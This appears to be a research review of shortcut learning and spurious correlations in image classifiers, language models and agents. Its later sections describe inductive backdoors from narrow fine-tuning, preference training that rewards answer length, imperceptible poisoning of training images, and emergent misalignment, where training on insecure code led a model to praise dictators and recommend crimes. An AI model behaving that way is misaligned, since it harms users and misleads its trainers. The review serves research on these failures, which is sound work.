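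### Batch noise, step size and the optimiser

Engineers usually compute each adjustment from a small random batch of examples rather than the whole dataset, so each step differs slightly from the one the full dataset would give. They also choose the learning rate, which sets how large the steps are. Both choices can affect which feature a network ends up using.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) treats each training example as a player with two strategies, strengthening the part of the network that detects the core feature or strengthening the part that detects the shortcut. The strategy that reduces the example's loss more becomes more common. In the paper's model, training on the whole dataset at once leads every example to the shortcut strategy, while the randomness of small batches leads them all to the core strategy.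 Noise in the data can instead strengthen the shortcut, because the network can lower its loss by memorising the noise.

The model assumes that the network contains separate parts for the two features, and it only approximates training in batches. The experimental support is modest. On coloured digits, where colour matched the label 90% of the time, a network trained on the whole dataset at once scored 97.10% on an ordinary test, and one trained in batches of 128 scored 98.06%. Colour was still informative in that test, so the scores are weak evidence of how far each network relied on it. More direct evidence came from how individual examples influenced the weights after training. These influences grouped mainly by colour with whole-dataset training and by digit with small batches. The result need not contradict LaBonte and Muthukumar, whose theorem also concerns batches but applies only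 when they are so large that they add little noise.

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that larger learning rates consistently made several kinds of network more robust to spurious correlations, up to the point where training became unstable. They trained the networks on artificial data, coloured digits, Waterbirds and photographs of celebrities. On ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs, larger learning rates also made networks rely less on backgrounds and textures.

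Barsbey and colleagues argue that large training steps quickly make a network confident, including about its mistakes. Suppose a network follows a cue that is right for 95% of examples. If it gives those examples a margin of 2 and the others a margin of −2, the misclassified 5% account for 47% of the usual logarithmic loss. If the margins grow to 6 and −6, they account for 99%. The exceptions then dominate training, almost as if the data contained many more of them. Across datasets, the networks whose exceptions reached the largest share of the loss during training were also the most accurate on unbiased tests. The researchers describe their account as far from a complete explanation.

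The optimiser, the rule that turns the measured error into a change of weights, also affects which features a model learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares plain gradient training with Muon, a newer optimiser that learns features at more even rates. Both were tested on pictures of digits with an extra pixel that revealed the label. Plain training did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature and simplicity bias favoured it. Muon did better when the pixel was bright. A bias towards the dominant feature can therefore help or harm, depending on whether people want the model to use that feature.

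### Features that do not predict the label

In all these cases, the unwanted feature had some relation to the label. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, prove that a network can also learn features unrelated to the label. Suppose that photographs of cows and camels have equally bright skies, so the sky doesn't help tell the animals apart. During training, a neuron may come to respond mostly to cows. Each cow photograph that activates it strengthens its weights on everything in the picture, including the sky. Camel photographs would cancel the effect on the sky, but they rarely activate the neuron, so they rarely change its weights. The neuron ends up responding to both cows and bright skies, so it responds more weakly to a cow photographed at night.

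In the mathematical model, the core features are enough to predict every label, and the network's training loss falls almost to zero, but its error is still large when the background features change. A linear network does not have this problem, because all examples change its weights and the effects on the background cancel out.

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory with CLIP, a model trained on images and captions that performs well on unfamiliar kinds of image. They trained new networks of the same design to reproduce CLIP's internal representations. The copies did about as well as the originals on familiar kinds of image, but on five sets of unfamiliar images based on ImageNet, they closed only about half of the gap in robustness between ordinary networks and CLIP. They argue that spurious correlations cannot explain the difference, since any in CLIP's representations should affect the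 original and the copy alike. But a copy that matches CLIP on the images used to train the copy may differ from CLIP on others for reasons besides contamination. More specific evidence comes from a network trained on small photographs with added red pixels. The pixels were unrelated to the labels, but the network's learned features showed visible changes in colour.

### What "reasonable" can still mean

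Calling the asthma rule "reasonable" was fair, but the word is too generous for a model that relies on a cue when the same data contain a more accurate feature. Each adjustment is still a sensible response to the model's current errors, but a series of such adjustments need not lead to the best model. The compression theory of Marty and colleagues can justify a simple rule when data are scarce, but not the solution learned by the linear model of Puli and colleagues, which memorised about a hundred exceptions when a single weight would have classified everything correctly.

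The second claim should therefore be weakened to say that using the pattern made the loss lower than it was at that point in training, though not necessarily lower than that of every other model training could have produced. Even this weaker claim does not hold for feature contamination, because the sky in the example never helps to predict the label. Feature contamination is not a coding error either, since it results from how nonlinear networks ordinarily learn.

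"Working as trained" must then refer to the whole training procedure, including the loss, learning rate, batch size and type of network, as well as the data. If engineers retrain a model on the same data with a larger learning rate and a harmful error disappears, the pattern in the data did not cause it alone. How often this would happen with today's largest models is unknown, because the proofs mostly concern linear models and two-layer networks, and the experiments used image networks far smaller than a current language model.

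## Experiments that alter the cues in a classifier's training data

Researchers can add a cue to ordinary photographs or sentences, or change an existing one, and then check whether a trained model's answers depend on it. Most of these experiments use classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The researchers have less control over their data than a theorist, who can decide which features the data in a mathematical model contain.

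### Birds on the wrong background

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds benchmark by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. They labelled gulls, pelicans, mallards and similar species as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on an ocean or lake and 95% of the landbirds in a forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test images, each class is split evenly between water and land backgrounds.

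The team trained ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on other photographs, until it classified every Waterbirds training image correctly. Its accuracy was 97.3% on new images mixed in the same proportions, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, where guessing would give 50%. The same two kinds of bird appear on both backgrounds, so this gap is good evidence for the account's third claim, that the trained model uses the pattern.

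The network had correctly classified all 56 training images of waterbirds on land. It probably learned many of these exceptions from details that did not carry over to new images, much as the linear model of Puli and colleagues memorised noise. Two variations support this explanation. After a single pass through the data, which gave the network little chance to memorise anything, its worst-group accuracy on new images was 6.7%. When a strong penalty on large weights kept the network from fitting every training image, worst-group accuracy was 35.7% in training and 21.3% on new images. Average accuracy on new images stayed above 93% in both variations.

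These results are from 2019, for a network design from 2015. In Fazla and Hashemi's 2026 experiment, a network learned the background before the bird, which shows that the effect still occurs in small image networks.

### Texture against shape

The unwanted cue in Waterbirds is the background, but a network can also rely on a feature of the animal itself that people treat as secondary, such as texture. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. ResNet-50 gave one of them, a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant.

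People and four image networks sorted the pictures, many of which were hard to recognise, into 16 categories. Counting only answers that matched the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

Texture was a very good cue in the ImageNet photographs used to train the networks. The researchers tested a network that could only combine evidence from patches nine pixels wide, too small to show an animal's outline. Its five best guesses still included the right answer for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the full ResNet-50.

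Geirhos and colleagues then changed the training data by redrawing every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This kept most of the shapes but made texture nearly useless for telling objects apart. The patch network scored only 10.0% on the redrawn images. When ResNet-50 was trained on them from scratch, it classified by shape 81% of the time. Its design therefore did not prevent it from learning shape, and its earlier reliance on texture came largely from the data.

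A network could also score well without relying on texture. One that trained on both sets of images, and then on the ordinary photographs alone, classified 76.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly, slightly more than the original network's 76.1%. The additional images may explain the gain, but the result fits the weaker version of the second claim, in which a cue lowers the loss at some point in training without being part of the best solution.

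Texture is also a doubtful example of a spurious feature. An elephant's skin is part of the elephant, and in ordinary photographs it nearly always appears with an elephant's shape. The answer "elephant" is a mistake only if people want the network to classify objects by shape, and almost nothing in ImageNet indicated that they did. The instructions told the human participants that there was no right or wrong answer. The four networks were designed between 2012 and 2015, so the percentages do not describe current image models.

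### Cues in a handful of examples

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, studied cues that appear in only a few examples, unlike the backgrounds in Waterbirds and the textures in ImageNet, which are present throughout the data. They added a pattern, either a small mark or a random speckle across the whole picture, to some of the training images of one class, such as aeroplanes. After training, they added the same pattern to test images and counted how often the network's probability for that class rose by more than ten percentage points.

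In training sets of 50,000 or 60,000 images, one to three images marked with the strongest speckle were enough to raise this count significantly. Small marks generally had less effect. The strongest speckle also caused errors in networks trained without it, but the count was higher in networks trained with it. Accuracy on unmarked test images hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not reveal the cue.

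A pattern this rare contributes almost nothing to the average loss. But because it occurs in only one class, it perfectly predicts the label of the few images that contain it, and a network that fits every training image closely can use it for those images. Yang and colleagues also analysed a simplified linear model, in which the effect jumps as soon as the share of marked examples rises above zero, if the pattern is strong compared with the random variation around it.

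To test more natural cues, Yang and colleagues used photographs labeled for both the object and the setting, such as autumn or water. They removed all training images with a particular setting, then put back ten that showed the same kind of object, which made up less than 0.02% of the data. In five of nine trials, the network then misclassified significantly more of the other objects in that setting as the chosen kind. They also cite an earlier face classifier whose training set included a photograph of Tony Blair in front of a pink background. The classifier rated anyone pictured against pink as more likely to be Blair.

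### Word overlap in sentence pairs

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied a cue that was already in the training data. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. Many models learn it from MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers. When every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, the first usually implies the second. This rule is correct for 2,158 of the MNLI pairs it applies to and wrong for 261, an accuracy of 89%. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the first sentence only, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can learn another shortcut to handle these and keep the rule.

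McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate 30,000 new pairs, half of which break the rule or a narrower version of it. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". They tested four models, including BERT, which was then among the best language models. All four were nearly always correct on pairs where the rule works, but where it fails their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would give 50%. BERT was wrong on every pair in which the subject and object had changed places.

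BERT probably had the information to tell subjects from objects, because it did well on another researcher's grammar test that requires this. But the training data rarely required it to use that information for this task. When McCoy and colleagues added rule-breaking pairs to the training data, the failures became less severe. Model design also mattered, since a model that received each sentence's grammatical structure did better on some of the difficult pairs after training on the same data.

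Later models do better on the test by McCoy and colleagues. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI. BERT scored about 52% on the test, barely more than a model would get by always answering that the first sentence implies the second. RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger initial training on text, scored 74%.

### Finding the cues a model uses

McCoy and colleagues had to suspect word overlap before they could test for it, but the UNMASK procedure proposes cues automatically. A language model reads training examples without their labels and generates candidate surface patterns as short computer tests, such as whether the second sentence contains the word "never". A program runs each test and keeps the patterns that correlate with a particular label in two separate portions of the data.

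That shows only that the pattern is in the data. To test whether a classifier uses it, Ravuru and Srivastava have a language model rewrite examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same. A second language model checks these rewrites, which are called counterfactual edits. The researchers then measure how far the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern falls.

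The procedure selected ten patterns in MNLI, including several forms of word overlap and negation. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. Neither model used the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although this combination multiplied the odds of the associated label by about ten. The account's first claim can therefore be true of a strong correlation even when its third claim is false.

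As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava applied the procedure to reviews that BERT had to classify as positive or negative. Words of praise are not spurious cues in this task because they express the sentiment it is meant to measure. By the procedure's criteria, BERT used none of the 13 patterns that had enough examples to test, and the average change in probability was below one percentage point. This suggests that the procedure does not flag every predictive word. But an edited review that is still positive must contain other signs of approval, which could keep BERT's answer the same even if it had used the deleted word.

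The method has other limits. It finds only patterns that a short computer test can express, so it misses cues such as topic or style. An edit may also change something besides the pattern. In an audit of 100 edits, 94 kept the correct label. When several patterns occur together, the procedure usually removes them all, so the measured effect may overstate the influence of each one.

RoBERTa's stronger initial training had reduced its reliance on word overlap, but not its tendency to associate naming a demographic group with toxicity. On a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless, both RoBERTa and BERT used all ten patterns that the procedure found, six of which involved words for demographic groups. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was 55.7%, compared with 59.0% for BERT.

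Ravuru and Srivastava also searched a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers that developers use to test reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. In one part of the collection, length and formatting distinguished the rejected answers from the preferred ones. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether a reward model relied on these cues, so this result supports only the first claim. BERT and RoBERTa are small by the standards of 2026, and the results from these two models do not show how often current chatbots use such patterns.

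### Patterns that people cannot see

Networks respond to patterns that people can notice, such as a forest, elephant skin or a repeated word, but also to patterns that people cannot see. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a model give a wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that when tiny changes to the pixels make a network call a photograph of a dog a cat, the answer can come from a pattern that the network was right to learn rather than from a malfunction.

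They define a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, the label y is 1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an adversary has made the most damaging change δ, within a set limit, to each image:

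average of the lowest possible y × f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose an animal's furriness and a fine pixel pattern both have an average of 0.5 by the first formula, and the permitted changes can lower y × f(x) by 0.2 for furriness and by 0.8 for the pattern. The average for furriness falls to 0.3, so furriness is a robust feature. The average for the pattern falls to −0.3, so the pattern now points to the wrong class and is a useful but non-robust feature. Ordinary training uses only unaltered images, so it does not favor furriness over the pixel pattern.

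To show that such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues carried out the following experiment:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. They chose a target class for each training photograph. In one version they chose it at random. In the other they used a fixed rule, so that all dogs, for instance, had the same wrong target.
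3. They adjusted the pixels of each photograph to make the network assign it to the target class. The limit on these changes works out at an average of about 1% of the brightness range.
4. They replaced the correct label with the target class. A person would see an ordinary photograph of a dog with the label "cat".
5. They trained a new network on these altered photographs alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

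They repeated the experiment on a reduced version of ImageNet. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered test photographs.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed-target result is especially surprising because a person who learned from those photographs would get every test photograph wrong. If every dog in the training data were labelled "cat", for example, the person would learn to call dogs cats. Only the tiny alterations contained evidence for the correct answers, so they must have included patterns that also occur in unaltered photographs of the target class and help to identify it.

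The experiment is strong evidence that a model can give a wrong answer without malfunctioning. The first network classified the altered dog as a cat because it responded to a pattern that does indicate cats in ordinary photographs. The network had learned to use that pattern because it was in the training data and helped to lower the loss. The answer is wrong because people want the network to classify a picture by what they can see in it.

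### Leaked features and genuine bugs

The journal *Distill* published several comments on this experiment in August 2019. One of them, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), tested whether altering a photograph of a dog so that the network classifies it as a cat also adds faint traces of visible cat features, such as a typical colour. The new network might have learned from these traces instead of from invisible patterns. Goh trained a linear classifier on the random-target photographs, using only ten simple features that small alterations provably cannot overturn. It classified 23.5% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly.

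Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that figure matches the result for the reduced ImageNet, and the CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%. Guessing would give 10%, so leakage explains at least 13.5 of the 53.3 points gained over guessing, or about a quarter. The share could be higher, because a more complex classifier might find more leaked features. On the fixed-target photographs, however, the same classifier scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so leakage does not explain that version's 43.7%. Goh considers it plausible that invisible features explain most of it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that concern about leakage was one of their main reasons for creating the fixed-target version.

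*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. Nakkiran altered photographs to fool one network while ten others, trained the same way from different random starting weights, still classified them correctly. These alterations fooled the original network 98.6% of the time. They fooled a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for alterations made in the usual way. When he repeated the fixed-target experiment with his alterations, the resulting network classified 2.5% of normal test photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% for the usual alterations.

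Nakkiran's results also show that visible features can still have more influence than invisible ones. With the usual alterations, the new network gave the answer it had learned to associate with the visible features 40.4% of the time and the correct answer 23.7% of the time. With a different limit on the size of the alterations, those figures were 27.3% and 33.2%. Engstrom and colleagues report that their networks favoured the invisible features, but Nakkiran's figures suggest that this depends on how researchers make the alterations.

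Nakkiran also constructed a task with no fragile features to learn. The images were entirely black or entirely white apart from slight noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier could have withstood changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. The network was robust after one pass through the data. Once it had trained until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, changes of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test image. Training rewarded the network for memorising wrong labels, but nothing in the data rewarded the resulting sensitivity to small changes, so that sensitivity fits this account's definition of a malfunction.

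Engstrom and colleagues accept these results. They claim that some adversarial examples rely on useful features, so fixing the bugs would not remove all of them. They write that they never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset is their only cause. They add that Nakkiran's alterations did not fool other networks, and that a new network learned nothing from them. They would expect both results if alterations work on many networks because those networks have learned the same features.

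Another comment suggested that the new network was only copying the first one. Engstrom and colleagues reply that it cannot have copied the weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs. They accept that it may have learned the same features, which is their own hypothesis, but if those features were useless, the new network would not have recognised unaltered photographs.

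### Do the invisible patterns depend on the training method?

All the networks in this debate had learned from labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether the invisible features are also useful to networks that learn from images without labels. They made two versions of CIFAR-10, one meant to contain only robust features and the other only non-robust ones, extracting both from networks trained with labels. They then trained networks on each version in four ways: using labels, matching altered copies of the same image, filling in missing patches, and removing added noise. They trained a simple classifier on each network's representations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy achieved with the original images.

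The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features, although the non-robust features did well with labelled training. Adversarial examples also transferred well between networks of different designs when both had learned from labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a training method rather than "real" features.

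This conclusion narrows the claim of Ilyas and colleagues but does not refute it. A pattern that helps predict labels is in the data, and using it lowers the loss of a network that learns from labels, even if the pattern is little use for filling in missing patches. The finding matters more for predictions about other models, because an invisible pattern that affects one network may have no effect on another that learns from the same images in a different way.

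### How common each kind is

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how many adversarial examples are bugs. They repeated the original experiment on CIFAR-10 and got accuracies of 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. They then scored each altered photograph by showing it and its unaltered version to four other networks trained in the same way as the attacked one. A score of 1 meant that the four networks' average output changed about as much as it would between ordinary photographs of the two classes, which indicates a shared feature. A score near 0 meant that their output hardly changed, which indicates a bug in the attacked network.

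Successful alterations scored below 0.1 more often when they were smaller. When each pixel value could change by at most one brightness step out of 255, 64% of them scored below 0.1. The share fell to 40% at three steps, 15% at five and 0.2% at eight. Many of the smallest successful alterations therefore exploit a malfunction, while nearly all of the larger ones exploit features that other networks have also learned.

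Two further results support the distinction. When Crawford and colleagues slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured the altered photographs, as in ordinary training, the classifier went back to the correct answer for about 86% of those designed to be bugs but kept the wrong answer for about 95% of the usual kind. They also tried a training method that finds weights that can be changed slightly without increasing the loss much. For alterations of one step of brightness, this method reduced the share of low scores from 64% to 28%, but changing the features that the networks shared still took alterations about as large as before.

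The score assumes that networks trained in the same way learn the same features. If only the network under attack had learned a useful feature, the score would wrongly count it as a bug. Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds probably lie on a continuous scale, so the percentages depend partly on where they set the cutoff.

Nakkiran points out that someone who could alter every training image could make a CIFAR-10 classifier confuse classes in a chosen way about 44% of the time. The changes would be imperceptible and all the labels would still be correct, so people inspecting the data would find nothing wrong.

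### Planted and natural cues

These experiments support the third claim best. The first claim is true by design where researchers planted the cue, and the Ilyas experiment established it for patterns nobody had planted. The evidence for the second claim is less direct, since the researchers mostly measured accuracy, not how much each cue lowered the loss. The experiments do not test whether people come to harm, because the researchers decided which answers were wrong and nobody depended on the results.

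Planted cues may also make models seem more prone to learning shortcuts than they are. In Waterbirds, a single cue with two values fills most of the picture and matches the label 95% of the time. Ordinary data contain many weaker cues that overlap with one another and with the features people want a model to use. Yang and colleagues found that strong speckle had a clear effect in every class and dataset they reported, but natural settings had one in only five of nine trials, even with ten examples. The MNLI combination was a strong natural cue, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa used it.

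Natural cues can still have larger effects than planted ones. Sagawa and colleagues also trained a network to recognise blond hair in 162,770 celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of them showed blond men, a correlation that nobody had designed. The network's average accuracy was 94.8%, but its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, lower than on Waterbirds. The researchers could measure this effect because the photographs were already labelled by gender, but most datasets have no labels for the cues a model might use.

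## Experiments on what language models infer from their training data

A classifier that relies on the wrong cue can only pick the wrong answer from a fixed list, but a language model can write about anything. A small set of training examples may therefore affect its answers on subjects the examples do not cover. Researchers usually study this by fine-tuning, which means taking a model already trained on an enormous amount of text and training it further on a much smaller dataset that they control. They know exactly what they added, but the result also depends on what the model had learned before.

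These experiments have produced three kinds of failure. A model may rely on a wrong cue, as image classifiers do with backgrounds. It may make an over-broad inference, one that fits the data but goes further than its trainers wanted. It may also pick up a hidden signal and acquire a trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait.

### Sentence patterns tied to subject areas

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested whether a model would learn to associate a subject area with a grammatical pattern. They took facts from Wikipedia about places, people, organisations and creative works, and sorted them into 17 types, such as the country a place is in. They gave each type its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. Facts about countries, for instance, took the form "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y".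 They kept the wording vague so that no word such as "located" would reveal the subject area.

They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 examples. They then tested whether each model could supply the second half of each fact, using either the pattern it had seen with that type of fact or a pattern from a different subject area. They presented each pattern in five ways. The table illustrates each one with a simpler question and gives the accuracy of the largest model, which has 13 billion weights.

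| Wording | Illustration | Usual pattern | Borrowed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 84% | 50% |

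The model did equally well with synonyms and antonyms, so the meanings of those words had little effect on its answers. But grammar alone was not enough, because accuracy fell to 13% with random words of the right parts of speech. Larger models were no less dependent on the pattern. With exact wording, a borrowed pattern lowered accuracy by 51 percentage points in the 1-billion-weight model, 41 in the 7-billion-weight model and 54 in the largest.

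This is good evidence that the models used the cue, but the design makes relying on it look less reasonable than it was. A vague sentence linking a person with something could be about her birthplace, her religion or her employer. Often only the pattern in the sentence indicated which fact the researchers wanted, so a model that ignored it would have had to guess. In ordinary writing, the words usually make clear which fact is meant.

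Shaib and colleagues also tested models they had not trained, using templates from FlanV2, a collection of instructions for fine-tuning. One task was to judge whether short texts were positive or negative. When the researchers replaced words with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% on this task with templates that counted as familiar and 48% with the others. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, and Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% with both.

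These figures are much weaker evidence. A template counted as familiar for a given text if the model had answered correctly with the template's exact wording, and unfamiliar otherwise. A model that gets a question wrong will probably also get a close rewording wrong, whatever the reason, so some gap would appear even without a link between grammar and subject. OLMo-2 is also the only one of these models known to have trained on FlanV2. The researchers did not test models that reason step by step before answering, as most leading models now do.

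### Agents that use a tool for the wrong reason

A wrong cue can also affect the steps a model takes before it answers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent (a language model that can take actions) to use web search and a Python interpreter. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The agent received a reward whenever its final answer was correct.

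The training set had 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for Python. In each run the researchers added one irrelevant cue, such as a tag that looked like a reference to a web index, to all the factual questions. They then put the same cue on mathematics problems and counted how often the agent searched the web.

The web-index tag raised the search rate on school-level problems by 39.2 points, from 0.9% to 40.1%, and on harder problems by 19.9 points. A "reference" tag raised it by 20.1 points on school-level problems and 7.7 points on harder ones. Agents trained without a cue searched at most 1.8 points more often when one appeared. Accuracy was 83.0% with the web-index tag and 84.4% without it, so a test that checked only final answers would hardly have revealed the problem.

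The agent did not need the cue, since factual questions are easy to tell from mathematics problems. But the cue was present whenever a search earned a reward, and a needless search reduced the reward only if it led to a wrong answer. When the researchers added a penalty for tool calls that another model judged unnecessary, the effect of the cue fell almost to zero.

In other runs, the researchers added cues suggesting computer code to the mathematics problems, but these did not produce a similar rise in needless use of Python. Yang and colleagues suggest that a shortcut forms only when the agent has learned to use the tool well. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed at about 45–50% on mathematics. The meaning of the cue also mattered. Code-like cues added to the factual questions increased searches by at most 3.5 points, although they predicted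 a useful search as reliably as the web-index tag had. The agent had presumably learned from earlier text that a web index goes with searching, which made the shortcut easier to form.

The explanation about skill is based on comparing one tool that the agent learned to use with one that it did not. All the runs used Qwen2.5-7B, and each condition was run only once. Having single runs also makes it hard to interpret a test of weaker correlations. In that test, one cue's effect on the harder problems was 21.7 points when it always accompanied factual questions, 11.7 points when it did so 80% of the time, and zero at 70%. The sharp drop may be a real threshold or may partly reflect chance.

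### Why more preference data does not help

Developers also train chatbots on pairs of answers, of which people or another model have marked one as better. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse a common version of this training, called direct preference optimisation. It raises the model's score for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Suppose that the score depends on two features, quality and length:

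score gap = w_q × (difference in quality) + w_l × (difference in length)

People want w_l, the weight that training adds for length, to be zero. Moya and colleagues solve for the weights using an approximation that holds when the score gaps are small. With one feature of each kind, both scaled so that the average squared difference is 1, their solution reduces to:

w_l = (2/β) × (m_l − r × m_q) / (1 − r²)

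Here m_q and m_l are how much preferred answers exceed rejected ones, on average, in quality and length, and r is the average product of the two differences. β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. If m_q is 0.6, m_l is 0.5 and r is 0.4, the weight on length is 65% of the weight on quality.

The weight on length is zero only if m_l equals r × m_q, which is 0.24 in this example. That would happen if annotators ignored length and longer answers were better in strict proportion. If preferred answers are longer than their quality accounts for, perhaps because length impresses annotators, the model learns to favour length as well.

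The number of pairs does not appear in the formula. More pairs of the same kind bring the trained weights closer to this solution, but the solution itself includes a preference for length. Moya and colleagues also found that more data did not stop a small neural network from relying on a spurious correlation. When they reversed the correlation at test time, the network's accuracy stayed at about 25% as they increased the training set from 2,000 pairs to 128,000.

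They also fine-tuned a small language model to choose between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while lobby size, number of employees and similar details only correlated with quality in the training data. The model chose correctly 92% of the time when those correlations held, 74% when the researchers removed them and 64% when they reversed them. Adding pairs of almost equally good hotels to the training data, with the "better" one picked at random, raised accuracy under reversed correlations to 87% and left it at 92% when the correlations held. These near-ties teach the model that a large lobby doesn't in itself make a hotel better, so the improvement supports the explanation.

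The mathematics assumes that the model's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and the hotels are artificial. A weight on length, like a weight on any other spurious feature, does harm only where the correlation fails, here where the longer answer is worse.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) provides evidence from data closer to what developers use. A cheap way to make preference pairs is to take the preferred answers from one model and the rejected answers from a weaker one. A model trained on such pairs became very good at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, but its own performance did not improve correspondingly. The paper attributes this to systematic differences other than quality between the two source models. The problem was smaller when the pairs came from a larger and more varied pool of models.

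### Old bird names

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can generalize too broadly from answers that were once correct. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 for three passes over 208 examples in which a user asks for the name of a bird species and the model replies with a name that was used in the 19th century but is now obsolete. Afterwards, the model often behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, even when the question had nothing to do with birds. For example, it said that the US has 38 states and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

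Other narrow datasets had similar effects. A model trained to use the German names of cities that are now in Poland or Czechia behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. Another model, trained to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish, gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Inside that model, features related to Israel in general were more active, but features related to Israeli food were not. The researchers saw the same kind of behaviour when they repeated some of the experiments on open models, so it is not limited to GPT-4.1.

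Betley and colleagues explain the bird result as a rough form of Bayesian inference, which combines how plausible an explanation was beforehand with how well it predicts the data. A modern assistant would hardly ever give 208 outdated names in a row. Two other explanations predict them equally well: the speaker belongs to the 19th century, or the speaker is modern but uses old names for birds. The comparison between these two is:

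P(19th century | names) / P(birds only | names) = P(19th century) / P(birds only)

Both explanations make the names equally likely, so the names drop out of the right-hand side, leaving only how plausible each explanation was before fine-tuning. The model's earlier training data included a great deal of text by 19th-century writers, and probably none by people who were old-fashioned only when writing about birds.

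A calculation with invented numbers shows how few examples this takes. Suppose the model initially gives the 19th-century speaker a probability of one in a million and the bird-only speaker one in a billion, and that each is 50 times as likely as a modern assistant to give an old name. After four names, the 19th-century speaker is about six times as probable as the modern assistant. After all 208, it is still 1,000 times as probable as the bird-only speaker, because both are equally likely to give the old names.

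The inference is sensible, since a person who found the same 208 answers in an unsigned notebook would also conclude that the writer was from another age. It is wrong only because the trainers wanted old bird names and nothing else, and no example showed this, which makes it a case of underspecification. Adding modern answers to questions on other subjects would make the 19th-century explanation much less likely.

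The Bayesian explanation came after the results, and Betley and colleagues say they have no general theory that predicts what a given dataset will do. The explanation describes which solution training tends to reach, but a language model does not literally compute these probabilities, and the mechanism may be simpler. The training method changed the model only slightly, so it probably used representations the model already had, which were more likely to include a general representation of the 19th century than a special one for birds.

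### Insecure code and bad advice

Emergent misalignment is a more troubling example of the same pattern. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many other ways. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the experiment that gave the phenomenon its name. Researchers fine-tuned a well-behaved model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, written in response to user requests that had not asked for insecure code. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when answering questions unrelated to programming.

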